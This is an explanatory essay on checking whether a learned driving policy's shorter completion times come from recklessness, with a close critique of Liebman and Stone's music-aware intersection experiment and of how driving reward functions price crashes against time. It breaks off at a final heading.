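# Does a learned driving policy that finishes faster simply drive more recklessly? Checking time savings against crash rates

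## Why a shorter completion time needs a crash check

Automated vehicles and robots that move among people have to reach a destination in reasonable time without hitting anyone. Researchers who compare two ways of controlling them therefore look at both travel time and crashes. Travel time is much easier to measure, because every finished trip provides a figure, while crashes are rare. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Projected Attainable Speed Space* that total travel time was the most common measure of driving efficiency in earlier work on automated vehicles.

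One driving policy may get a car across an intersection two seconds sooner than another because it correctly predicted that the oncoming driver would wait, because it dropped a pause that protected nobody, or because it pulls out into gaps that are sometimes too small. The completion time is the same in all three cases, and only crash rates can begin to distinguish them.

### Terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a vehicle or robot chooses its next action from what it observes. Most of the policies below are learned, meaning that software adjusted them over many practice runs to raise a numerical score, but a hand-written rule such as "go when the nearest car is more than 4.5 seconds away" is also a policy. A *trial* is one run of the task (simulation papers call it an episode), and it ends when the vehicle reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of time. *Completion time* is the time from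 the start of the trial until the vehicle reaches the goal, so a trial that ends in a crash has no completion time.

The *crash rate* is the number of crashes divided by *exposure*, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. In an experiment, exposure is usually the number of trials. On the road, it is the distance driven. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that an insurance-industry study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless taxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

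Which of two driving policies looks safer can depend on whether crashes are counted per episode or per kilometre. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares a dozen ways of training a simulated car in city traffic. During training, a policy whose only feedback was a penalty for crashing crashed in 8.3% of episodes, while one whose reward function came from a language model crashed in 93%. Per kilometre, however, the penalty-only policy had 130.8 crashes and the other had 0.81, because the penalty-only car covered about 14 metres per episode and the other nearly 1.3 kilometres. (Dividing average crashes by average distance gives roughly 6 per kilometre for the penalty-only car, so the published figure must come from another way of averaging, but that car still has the higher rate.) Another policy had no crashes on the test routes, but it travelled only 3.6 metres. It is therefore misleading to report a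 crash rate without a time or distance, or a time or distance without a crash rate.

A policy's time and crash rate depend on its *action mix*, the share of decisions in which it drives fast, slows or brakes. Liebman and Stone (2023), in *Utilizing Mood-Inducing Background Music in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave their simulated car these three choices. A policy lies on the *trade-off frontier* if no change to it can improve either its time or its crash rate without worsening the other. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to map such a frontier from the recorded driving of real automated vehicles, with interaction as a third dimension beside safety and efficiency.

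### Where a time gain comes from

A policy that predicts other road users better can take gaps it would otherwise have let pass, and can hold back when another driver is not going to yield, so it should save time while its crash rate stays level or falls. A policy can also save time by dropping needless caution, which is waiting or slowing that prevents no crash. Zhao and colleagues name overly conservative yielding as an obstacle to the deployment of automated vehicles, and a policy that gives it up should be faster at an unchanged crash rate. A policy that accepts more risk saves time by taking gaps or driving at speeds that raise its crash rate. From here on, *reckless* describes only a policy that saves time in this last way, with crashes weighted by their severity where that is known.

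In *RACP* (2024), a study of planning under uncertainty, a planner that considered only the most probable behaviour of the other cars at a simulated intersection outperformed one that also prepared for less likely behaviour, but it collided more often.

Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, show the difference between predicting better and risking more in a single graph. They simulated a car turning at a T-junction without traffic lights. One policy was a threshold rule under which the car went once the approaching traffic was more than a set number of seconds away. The other was a planner that estimated whether each approaching car was holding its speed or changing it, simulated the possible results of its own actions, and picked the best action. Each policy had a setting that traded time against crashes, and varying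 it traced a curve on the graph. The rule's setting was the threshold, and the planner's was a small penalty on every action, which discouraged delay. Raising the penalty moved the planner along its own curve, making it cross sooner at more risk of collision. But the planner's curve as a whole was better than the rule's on both time and collisions. The gap between the curves reflects everything the planner does better, including prediction, and a policy can save time by moving from the worse curve to the better one without taking on more risk.

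Better prediction and less needless caution have nearly the same effect on the crash rate, so telling them apart requires looking at the policy's actions and the surrounding traffic. Speed alone is a poor guide because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, 30 km/h may be close to the best attainable speed in congestion and far below it on an open road.

A slower policy is not necessarily safer, either. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot to cross a simulated room full of pedestrians, then added a rule that halted it whenever it estimated that a collision was less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, collisions rose from 17.4% of trials to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot, and time-outs rose from 0.4% to 14.0%. Some of this is an artefact of the simulation, in which pedestrians steer around the robot but never slow down for it.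 Malmir and colleagues hold that among real people a temporary stop is the safer failure.

### Trials that never finish

Many studies average completion time over successful trials only. Examples include work by Malmir and colleagues, *GaussFly* (2026) on camera-guided navigation, and *Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022) on a robot entering a crowded elevator. Liebman and Stone also left crashed trials out of their averages, to avoid distorting the distribution. They then compared crash rates separately, because a faster model might simply be more reckless.

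Leaving crashed trials out of the mean completion time can make a policy look faster when it isn't. Suppose a careful policy completes 80 easy trials in 10 seconds each and 20 hard ones in 20 seconds each, for a mean of 12 seconds. A second policy drives identically, except that it crashes in 10 of the hard trials. Its mean over the 90 trials it finishes is (80 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 90, or 11.1 seconds, which is almost a second shorter even though it didn't drive faster in any trial.

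The direction of the bias depends on which trials are missing from the mean. If the rival had crashed in 10 easy trials instead, its mean would have risen to 12.2 seconds. Crashes probably cluster in crowded and complicated trials, which also take longest, so leaving them out usually makes the policy that crashes look faster.

When Malmir and colleagues increased the number of pedestrians from five to ten, their robot's mean time rose only from 8.91 to 9.72 seconds, while collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% to 17.4%. With ten pedestrians, the average left out more than a fifth of the trials because they had failed. If each failed trial is counted at the 20-second limit, the means become about 9.6 and 11.9 seconds, and the slowdown grows from 0.8 to 2.3 seconds.

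Researchers have tried several repairs. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), on two-armed robots, counts every failure as twice the mean time of the successes. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) counts it as a flat 30 seconds, although its trials last at most 18. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) reports the average length of all episodes however they end, which includes the crashed runs but stops their clock at the moment of impact. Applied to the example above, on the assumption that each crash comes 5 seconds into the trial, the methods give these results:

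| Treatment of crashed trials | Careful policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 12.0 s | 11.1 s |
| Clock stops at the crash | 12.0 s | 10.5 s |
| Counted as twice the mean successful time | 12.0 s | 12.2 s |
| Counted as 30 s | 12.0 s | 13.0 s |
| Only trials that both policies complete | 11.1 s | 11.1 s |

Stopping the clock at the crash distorts the comparison further, because an early crash then counts as a quick trip. The penalties rank the two policies correctly, but someone has to choose how many seconds a crash counts for. Only the method in the last row shows that the two drive equally fast. It counts crashes separately and requires both policies to face the same trials. *ScanDreamer* (2026), on drone flight, meets that condition by flying every policy through the same 1,560 test episodes, and it counts the episodes in which only one of two policies reaches a given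 outcome. Experiments with human drivers can rarely meet it, because people do not repeat their actions exactly.

Another fix is to score each trial against the fastest possible time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) gives a failed trial zero and a successful one T / max(C, T), where C is the robot's time and T is the shortest time its dynamics allow. If the careful policy's times are already the fastest possible, it scores 1.00 and the policy that crashes scores 0.90. According to the paper, this is better than a plain average over successes because an average doesn't show how well the robot could have done and can't be compared between small and large environments.

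Time-outs should be counted as well as crashes. Experimenters set a time limit for each trial, and robotics researchers treat the share of trials that reach it as the standard sign of a robot that has frozen. Leaving these trials out makes an overcautious policy look better than it is, just as leaving out crashes does for a reckless one. The elevator study therefore reports success, collision and time-out rates that add up to one. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) does much the same. For one agent, it reports 88% successes, 4% collisions and 8% time-outs, along with an average crossing time of 25.32 seconds.

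Large simulations can also introduce a less obvious bias because they run thousands of trials in parallel and restart each one when it ends. Within a fixed period, more short trials finish than long ones, so early crashes can be overcounted. Malmir and colleagues avoided this by counting only the first trial in each of 10,000 parallel copies and letting every one run to its end.

### Harder crashes, and other people's brakes

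A crash rate counts a scrape at walking pace and a broadside at full speed equally. In one experiment, *DriveVLM-RL* removed the penalty for crashing and tested the resulting policies on ten routes, with three training runs each. One policy averaged 0.13 collisions per episode at an impact speed of 4.59 km/h, and another averaged 0.20 at 0.69 km/h. The first policy is safer by collision frequency but worse by severity. These averages represent only about four collisions for the first policy and six for the second, and impact speeds varied widely between training runs, so the results illustrate the difference between frequency and severity but are weak evidence for ranking the policies.

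A vehicle's completion time also doesn't measure how much it makes other traffic brake. In the right-turn scenario of Bouton and colleagues, neither the planner nor the threshold rule had a collision in a thousand simulations. The planner crossed 0.08 seconds faster (10.65 seconds against 10.73), but other traffic spent 0.37 seconds braking per crossing instead of 0.12. Bouton and colleagues attribute this to the reward function, which penalized the car for its own actions but not for making others brake or wait.

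Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, describe the same pattern in a simulated left turn. A car that optimises only its own cost turns at once and forces an oncoming human driver to brake. They observe that as such optimisation improves, cars go from too conservative to too aggressive, and they propose adding the other driver's inconvenience to the car's own cost:

inconvenience = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in a reference case)

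Cost here combines safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the goal. Because of the zero, the car earns no credit for leaving the other driver better off than in the reference case. Sun and colleagues try three reference cases: a world without the automated car, one in which it does everything it can to help the other driver, and one in which it carries on as before. When a human wanted to turn right across the automated car's path, the car yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third. So there is no neutral way to measure how much time a vehicle takes from others, but leaving that time out treats it as zero. The effect on other drivers also matters for the crash rate, because a policy may avoid crashes only because they brake.

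### Reading time and crashes together

A new policy can be faster or slower than the old one, and it can crash more or less often. If it is faster and crashes less, recklessness does not explain its gain, provided that both averages cover comparable trials, its crashes are no more violent and other road users are no worse off. If it is slower and crashes more, it is worse on both counts. These conclusions depend on knowing which policy crashes more, and a small experiment often lacks the statistical power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) to establish that.

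The other two results are ambiguous. A faster policy that crashes more may well be reckless, but its extra crashes can also come from mistaken predictions. Bouton and colleagues' planner completed left turns in 10.37 seconds, compared with 10.77 for the threshold rule, but it crashed in two of a thousand runs (0.2%), while the threshold rule never crashed. They suspect that the planner's model of other drivers did not match the simulator's. With only two crashes, the difference could also be due to chance.

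A slower policy with fewer crashes may be prudent, overly cautious, or quite possibly some of each. In *ReBound* (2026), which covers fast driving around a track, one training variant collided less than the standard method but settled into driving at 0.59 metres per second. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of traffic with 70% connected and automated vehicles, in which conflicts between vehicles fell substantially and average travel time rose by 2.6%. Whether the reduction in conflicts justified the longer travel time depends on how many of those conflicts would have ended in a crash, and how bad the crashes would have been.

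## An intersection experiment with people and a learning car

Liebman and Stone compared two learned policies that each drove a simulated car across an intersection while a person was also crossing it. Their inputs were the same except that one policy also received a signal for whether the person was listening to happy or sad music. That policy finished sooner, which Liebman and Stone attributed to better prediction of what people would do rather than to recklessness.

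### The earlier study of music and driving

Liebman, White and Stone (2018), in *On the Impact of Music on Decision Making in Cooperative Tasks*, had first asked whether music changes how people drive near another car. The other car did not learn. The program chose the car's speed and waiting time at random in each trial, and the car always gave way if the person reached the intersection first. Liebman (2019) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Sequential Decision Making in Artificial Musical Intelligence*, that the car's speed was between 0.3 and 0.7 of the person's maximum. At that maximum, a person who never stopped could cover the whole road in 3 seconds. The person therefore almost always decided who went first.

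Twenty graduate students took part, but the researchers dropped two who drove straight ahead in every trial without regard to the other car. The other 18 each drove 96 trials in blocks of 12. Each block had a new song, and the songs alternated between happy and sad. The happy songs were upbeat and mostly in major keys, and the sad ones were slow and mostly in minor keys. A separate group of 40 people had rated each song's mood on a seven-point scale, and their ratings matched the labels.

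Under sad music people drove more slowly but passed closer to the other car. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as each of these less than one time in twenty (p < 0.05). Under happy music people were more likely to enter the intersection first, but the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.1). Liebman and colleagues call the driving under sad music riskier and less considerate when they report the distances, but in their discussion they suggest that it was slower, more cautious and therefore safer. The data allow both descriptions because faster driving went with more distance from the other car (a correlation of 0.75). This may be because a driver who goes first and quickly is gone before the other car arrives.

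Knowing the music can help a car only if music changes people's driving enough to matter, and the evidence for that is mixed. Liebman and colleagues reported that the differences in speed and waiting time were larger, and significant, in trials where the other car waited less than 4 seconds. In his thesis, however, Liebman reports that the differences between happy and sad music are no longer significant after the same split of the trials.

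### The task

In the later experiment, the car and the person had much the same aim, to cross quickly without a crash. The participants were 22 graduate student volunteers, who could drive forward, reverse or brake. Liebman and Stone told them to cross safely and warned that the other car might be unpredictable. After about three minutes of practice, each participant drove 192 trials in 16 blocks of 12, again with alternating happy and sad songs. A trial ended when both cars had reached the far side or when they collided, and the program then showed both cars' completion times.

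| Phase | Trials per person | Trials in all | How the car chose its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 96 | 2,112 | At random |
| Music-unaware policy | 48 | 1,056 | Learned, with 8 inputs |
| Music-aware policy | 48 | 1,056 | Learned, with 9 inputs |

Exploration always came first. The order of the other two phases varied between participants so that neither policy had the advantage of always coming last.

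The car chose FAST, SLOW or BRAKE at three points: at the start, halfway to the intersection and at the intersection. If it braked, it stood still for a random 3 to 5 seconds and then chose again. That is a long wait in this task, since a trial lasted roughly 6 seconds, estimated from a session of about 30 minutes after subtracting the three-second pauses between trials and blocks.

Both policies received eight numbers describing the state of the trial. Five measured the position and speed of each car and the time elapsed. The other three were yes-or-no values for whether the car had finished, whether the person had finished and whether the two had crashed. The music-aware policy received a ninth value, which marked the music as happy or sad. The researchers had labelled the songs beforehand, so the car did not analyse the music.

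### How the car learned

The car's reward for a trial was

r = −t − 100 × crashed

where t is the completion time, presumably in seconds, and *crashed* is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. A clean crossing in 6 seconds scores −6, a clean crossing in 10 seconds scores −10, and a crash after 3 seconds scores −103. One second therefore counts for about as much as one percentage point of crash probability.

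To learn from these rewards the car used a deep Q-network (DQN), the method of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward that the car can expect if it takes a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. The network calculates these estimates, and learning consists of correcting them:

1. The network takes in the eight or nine numbers, passes them through two layers of 32 artificial neurons each, and puts out three Q-values, one each for FAST, SLOW and BRAKE.
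2. During exploration the car ignores the Q-values and acts at random, while the program stores each state, the action taken and the state that followed.
3. When the trial ends, the program assigns the reward to every decision in it and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9 for each step back in time. After a three-decision crossing worth −6, the last decision receives −6, the one before it −5.4 and the opening one about −4.9.
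4. The program then draws 20 trials at random from all those stored so far and trains the two networks on them for 100 rounds. Training moves each Q-value towards the target Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′). Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that the car could take there.
5. In the second half of the session, the car takes the action with the highest Q-value.

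Programmers call training on stored trials *experience replay*. Successive moments of driving are very similar, and *Playing Atari* gives such similarity as a reason to train on a random mixture of old and new experience. The method requires a learner that can learn from actions it would not have chosen. Q-learning can do this, so Liebman and Stone could train both networks on the same random trials. Because the two policies had identical experience, any systematic difference between them should come from the music signal.

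The networks had little experience to learn from, however. The music-aware network has 1,408 connection strengths to adjust (9 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 3), and it had data from 96 trials of one person's driving when it took over. Training also samples stored experiences uniformly, so a given crash is no more likely to be picked than a given routine crossing, although a crash changes the Q-values far more when it is picked.

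### Faster crossings and more stops

Both learned policies crossed faster on average than the random car, and the music-aware policy crossed faster than the music-unaware one. Liebman and Stone report p-values far below 0.001 for all these comparisons, using two statistical tests. The music-aware policy's advantage was larger under sad music, when people tended to drive more slowly, and Liebman and Stone conclude that the policy had learned to exploit this.

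The saving in seconds can't be worked out from their text because they show completion times, action shares and crash rates only in bar charts, without stating the values. Liebman does the same with the times and crash rates in his thesis. They report an effect size of 0.13, without naming the measure, and infer from it that 19 or 20 participants would have been enough. That calculation applies to completion times, and finding a difference in crash rates usually takes far more data.

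The improvement over the random car is weak evidence of skill. Liebman and Stone take it to mean that both policies had learned something about the other driver's intentions. But a car that picks one of three actions at random brakes about a third of the time, including at the start and halfway to the intersection, where there is no one to stop for. With an average wait of 4 seconds, braking at those two points adds about 2.7 seconds per trial. Neither learned policy braked at either point, so each could have beaten the random car by learning not to stop on an empty road, without learning anything about people.

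Comparing the two learned policies is more informative. Music does not change the road or how the cars move, so if the extra input helps, it must be because it carries information about the person. In the exploration phase, when the car's behaviour could not depend on the music, Liebman found that people's own completion times differed between happy and sad songs (p < 0.05), so there was something for the policy to learn. This is a good argument that the music-aware policy used information about people, but it could have used it recklessly. For example, a car might learn that people drive slowly when sad music plays and start racing them to the intersection.

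The actions of the two policies are consistent with either account. The music-aware policy chose SLOW far less often than the music-unaware policy and FAST far more often, and the differences were much larger under sad music. It also chose BRAKE more often, though both policies braked only at the intersection. When Liebman and Stone broke the choices down by decision point and type of music, the policies differed significantly only at the intersection, where they did so for all three actions.

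They found the extra braking somewhat counter-intuitive and explained it as a form of balance, in which a car that drives faster overall has to brake more often to avoid crashing. Each stop delayed the car by 3 to 5 seconds, so one additional stop in every hundred trials would have raised its average time by about 0.04 seconds. The music-aware policy was still faster, so driving FAST instead of SLOW saved more time than the extra stops added.

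### The crash check

Liebman and Stone thought it was especially important to check crash rates here because the music signal had changed the car's actions so much. They compared average crash rates during exploration, under the music-unaware policy, and under the music-aware policy, and reported the results for happy and sad music separately.

The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless judged the results "sufficient to assuage the suspicion" that the music-aware policy was faster merely because it drove recklessly, and said the results seemed to suggest the opposite trend, if anything. They did not report which test they used, a p-value, the number of crashes or a confidence interval (the range of true values that the data do not rule out).

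A lack of significance means that the data did not establish a difference in either direction, which can happen because the crash rates are nearly equal or because there were too few crashes to tell. In other passages, Liebman and Stone make a stronger claim. At the start of their results they write that the music-aware policy kept its crash rate "at least as low as" that of the other policy, and in the discussion they write that the car improved its completion time "without increasing the risk of crashing". They report no further analysis to support this firmer wording. The thesis from four years earlier already contains both the cautious and the firm wording, so the change did not come from new data either.

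Summaries of the work leave out the crash comparison. The abstract of Liebman's *Impact of Music on Person-Agent Interaction* (2020), the book version of the thesis chapter, describes results "suggesting" that a learning agent can model the effect of music. In the abstract of the 2021 workshop version, *Leveraging Information about Background Music in Human-Robot Interaction*, the results "clearly indicate" that the car can use the music to predict people better, and the 2023 paper repeats this. Neither the workshop abstract nor the 2023 one mentions crashes. UT Austin's news item for a general audience, *Transforming Human-Robot Interaction Through Mood Inducing Music* (2024), then presented "safer and more intuitive interactions" as the eventual benefit, although the crash comparison had no significant result.

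The random car also makes the crash rates harder to interpret. As Liebman and Stone word it, their finding of no significant difference covers all three phases, and elsewhere they describe the crash rates as about the same in all conditions. This would mean that a car choosing its actions at random crashed about as often as one trained with a penalty of 100 for crashing. The random car's many stops may have prevented crashes. People may also have prevented most collisions themselves, whatever the car did, in which case a reckless policy could have had an ordinary crash rate because the people facing it were careful.

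Recklessness would be most likely to appear under sad music. The music-aware policy gained the most time there, and people in the 2018 study left less room between themselves and the other car when listening to sad music. If the blocks alternated as described, each policy drove 24 trials per participant under sad music, or 528 in all. Liebman and Stone show the crash rates for these trials in their chart but do not discuss them separately.

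The researchers' interpretation is still defensible. The observed trend favoured the music-aware policy, so the best single guess from these data is that its crash rate was no higher. The policy also braked more at the only place where the two cars could meet, which would be unexpected if it simply ignored the risk of collision. The researchers describe the results as primarily a proof of concept and call for further experiments in other settings and with a wider range of music. A very large increase in crashes seems unlikely on this evidence. A modest one remains possible, but we can't tell how large it might be without knowing how many of the 1,056 trials per policy ended in a crash.

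### Weak points in the design

Leaving crashed trials out of the completion times probably made little difference in this experiment. Suppose each crash removed a trial that would otherwise have taken 4 seconds longer than average, about the length of one stop. Each additional percentage point of crashes would then shorten the average by about 0.04 seconds. That could explain a saving of a few hundredths of a second but not half a second, so the missing averages matter here too.

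A more serious limitation is that Liebman and Stone trained both policies with one reward function and one learning method. Their experiment therefore provides only one point per policy, not a curve like those of Bouton and colleagues. If the music-aware policy really did have a slightly higher crash rate, we could not tell whether the music-unaware policy could have matched its time at the same crash rate. Retraining both policies with crash penalties of, say, 50 and 200 would have helped to answer that, but would have required many more sessions with participants.

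The very low p-values also call for some caution. The design implies that the car learned afresh with each participant, so the experiment compared 22 pairs of networks, each trained on a different person's driving. Trials with the same network are not independent, and a few pairs in which the music-aware network happened to turn out well could have influenced the averages. Liebman and Stone used unpaired tests, although every participant faced both policies, so they could have compared the policies within each participant. They repeated the analysis ten times, each time with 16 randomly chosen participants, and got the same result every time. This makes it less likely that one or two people produced the result, but any two groups of 16 share at least 10 people, so the ten repetitions are far from independent.

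A third network, trained with a meaningless ninth input such as a coin toss, would also have been useful. If it had been no faster than the music-unaware network, the advantage would clearly have come from the music and not just from adding an input.

The participants also kept learning during the session. By the time they met either learned policy, they had driven 96 trials against a car that often stopped for no reason, and the networks had learned from how people responded to that car. People may have responded to a faster, more purposeful car in ways the networks had not learned to predict. Varying the order of the two policies cancels out gradual changes, such as participants getting better at the controls, but it does not remove the effect of the first policy on how people respond to the second. A participant who had learned to yield to the more aggressive car might have kept yielding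 to the other one, which would have made the two policies look more alike than they were in both crashes and times.

Crashes in the experiment also put no one in danger, since the trial ended and the next one began. Participants were told to avoid collisions, but they may have taken chances they would not take in a real car. The crash rates therefore cannot show how often either policy would crash among real drivers, even if the comparison between the two policies is sound.

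Finally, Liebman and Stone do not report whether people's completion times differed between the two learned policies. The program displayed the person's time next to the car's after every completed trial, so the comparison would have been easy to make. Liebman's thesis compares people's times only between happy and sad music, and only for the exploration phase. If people took longer to cross when the music-aware policy was driving, at least part of its advantage came from making them wait. If they crossed at least as quickly, it would be much harder to explain the car's shorter times by aggressive driving, and the claim that the policy predicted people better would have support that the crash rates alone do not provide.

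## How a reward function prices a crash against time

The reward function in Liebman and Stone's experiment subtracted one point per second and 100 points for a crash. Any reward function that penalizes both time and crashes implies an *exchange rate*, the increase in crash probability that cancels out the benefit of saving one second. A policy trained on such a reward can score higher by crashing more often if doing so saves enough time, so its recklessness may come directly from the penalty its designers chose.

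### The exchange rate

Let T be a policy's mean time, p its probability of crashing in a trial and C the crash penalty. Under the reward −t − C × crashed, the policy's average reward is −(T + C × p). Policy A therefore beats policy B when

T_A + C × p_A < T_B + C × p_B

A faster policy A earns a higher expected reward than a slower one whenever the seconds it saves exceed C times the crash probability it adds, where C is the crash penalty measured in seconds. Each second saved offsets a rise of 1/C in that probability, which is one percentage point when C = 100.

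Three invented policies show how much the best choice depends on C. The last three columns give T + C × p, and the best policy in each column is the one with the lowest figure.

| Policy | Mean time | Crash rate | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 s | 5% | **5.5** | 10.0 | 505 |
| Middle | 6 s | 1% | 6.1 | **7.0** | 106 |
| Slow | 9 s | 0.1% | 9.01 | 9.1 | **19** |

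The fast policy earns the highest reward when C is below 25, the middle one when C is between 25 and about 333, and the slow one above that. A large penalty can only select the safest policy available, and even the slow policy crashes once in a thousand trials.

T is the mean time over all trials here, and the clock stops at a crash, so a crash also stops the time penalty from growing. If a car crashes 3 seconds before it would have finished, the net penalty for the crash is C − 3. This reduction hardly matters at C = 100, but at C = 10 it removes 30% of the crash penalty.

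Many reward functions penalize each decision instead of each second. Bouton and colleagues gave their intersection planner a penalty of 2,000 for a collision and about 5 for each action, so a collision counted as much as about 400 actions. Other reward functions also reward the car for arriving, and a car that crashes and stops loses that reward too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, a penalty between 1 and 5 for a collision, and a penalty between 0 and 0.05 for each action. With the lowest collision penalty and the highest action penalty, a crash lowers the total by 2, counting the lost reward for arriving, which is as much as 40 actions. When the action penalty is zero, the reward function doesn't directly penalize taking longer.

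### Prices in recent driving rewards

Recent reward functions often make it harder to see how much a crash counts. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, with no penalty for time. The car can keep driving after a collision, so a trip with one collision that still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than the zero a car scores by never moving.

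*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision anywhere in a stretch replaces its whole score with −5 and cancels the value of everything afterwards, so the car can't offset a crash by driving well just before it. But the effective penalty depends on the reward the car would otherwise have received, so it loses less reward by crashing in a traffic jam than on an open road.

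The price can also be an input to the policy. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car its own penalty for hitting another vehicle:

penalty = C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with C drawn at random between 0 and 1

The cars also earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints lay about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit. A car with C = 1 loses 2 points for a collision at 10 m/s, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. With C = 0.1, the penalty equals the reward for about 4 seconds of driving. From C = 0.5 upwards, a collision also ended the car's run, so it lost its later rewards. Sisask and colleagues gave cars different values of C to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver, from those who avoid collisions above all else to those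 who largely ignore them. In testing, they set the penalties to their maximum.

### Comparing a drive with staying parked

A crash penalty of 100 or 0.75 means little until converted into a crash rate. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Stone, who ran the intersection experiment with Liebman, is a co-author. The team reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train cars, and examined ten in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information.

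Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. This usually happens because the car earns points for distance or speed before it crashes. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre and, by their account, subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

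The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would tolerate. They looked for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

At any lower p, the car does better by not driving. The ratio p / (1 − p) gives the number of successful trips per crash, and the crashed trip adds half a path length because it ends halfway:

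distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

One of the two reward functions comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections with a restricted view. The car paid 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and earned 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a successful crossing of 4 seconds over a path of about 0.02 km. The calculation then runs as follows:

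1. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
3. A car that stays put until the 20-second limit pays for 100 steps and scores −1.
4. The indifference point is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349.
5. The distance is (0.8349 / 0.1651 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision.

The car therefore scores better by driving than by waiting, even if it crashes in almost one crossing in six. Yet this reward function penalizes a crash more heavily relative to time than the one in the intersection experiment. A crash lowers the score by 11 points, counting the lost reward for arriving, and each second lowers it by 0.05, so a crash is equivalent to 220 seconds. Driving scores better despite so many crashes because a waiting car earns nothing and loses points every second.

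The strictest of the nine belonged to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. It broke even at 1.02 km per collision. (The crash score printed in the appendix, −515.71, does not fit this result, but the penalty formula applied at the stated speed does.)

Knox and colleagues compared the reward functions with police-reported crashes per kilometre among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes. They also estimated a rate for drunk teenagers, using an estimate that drivers over the legal alcohol limit crash 37 times as often. American law lets sober teenagers drive and forbids drunk driving, so the two rates give a very rough idea of what society tolerates. The drunk teenager would crash about once every 2,000 km, and none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely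 than that. Even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving by a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards should not apply to it.

The same test works on newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for hitting a person is only 1.5 times the penalty for hitting a vehicle, and both are smaller than the reward for arriving. If a parked car scores zero and we ignore the smaller rewards for speed and progress, a policy matches the parked car's average score when 37.5% of its trips succeed and the rest hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The trained car may be far more careful than this,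 because the reward is only one part of a method aimed at controlling rare risks.

### Objections to reading a reward as a price

Researchers often choose a training reward because it helps a car learn, not to state what a crash is worth. Knox and colleagues found *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes, in 13 of the 19 publications. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The penalties in these papers are therefore poor evidence of what the researchers think about safety, but they still determine which policy gets the highest score. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaped rewards stated the true objective separately. Knox and colleagues recommend stating both the shaped reward and the true objective, and reporting scores on each.

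*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) shapes the reward with a penalty for coming too close to other vehicles and obstacles, in addition to the usual collision penalty. The car can then learn from close calls without having to crash first. But it is also penalized for close calls that don't end in a crash, so the collision penalty alone no longer shows how heavily the reward function penalizes risk.

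With a realistic penalty, an unskilled car might also learn never to move, because at first almost every attempt to drive ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. These suggestions answer the objection in principle, but they leave it to later research to show that they work.

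Simulated crashes also differ from real ones. They hurt nobody, and a simulator may count a light touch that no driver would report to the police. Isele and colleagues' cars also only crossed intersections, where crashes concentrate, while the human figures include long stretches of easy road. This makes the comparison in kilometres too harsh on the simulated cars, but it can't explain a gap of this size. If an ordinary trip included one such intersection per kilometre, six crossings per crash would still mean only about 6 km per crash, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager.

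The objection is stronger for a car that never leaves the simulator. A low crash penalty does no harm there, and researchers can use the trained policy to compare learning methods. But they can't infer from its high score that it drives safely enough for a public road.

### Rewards in money

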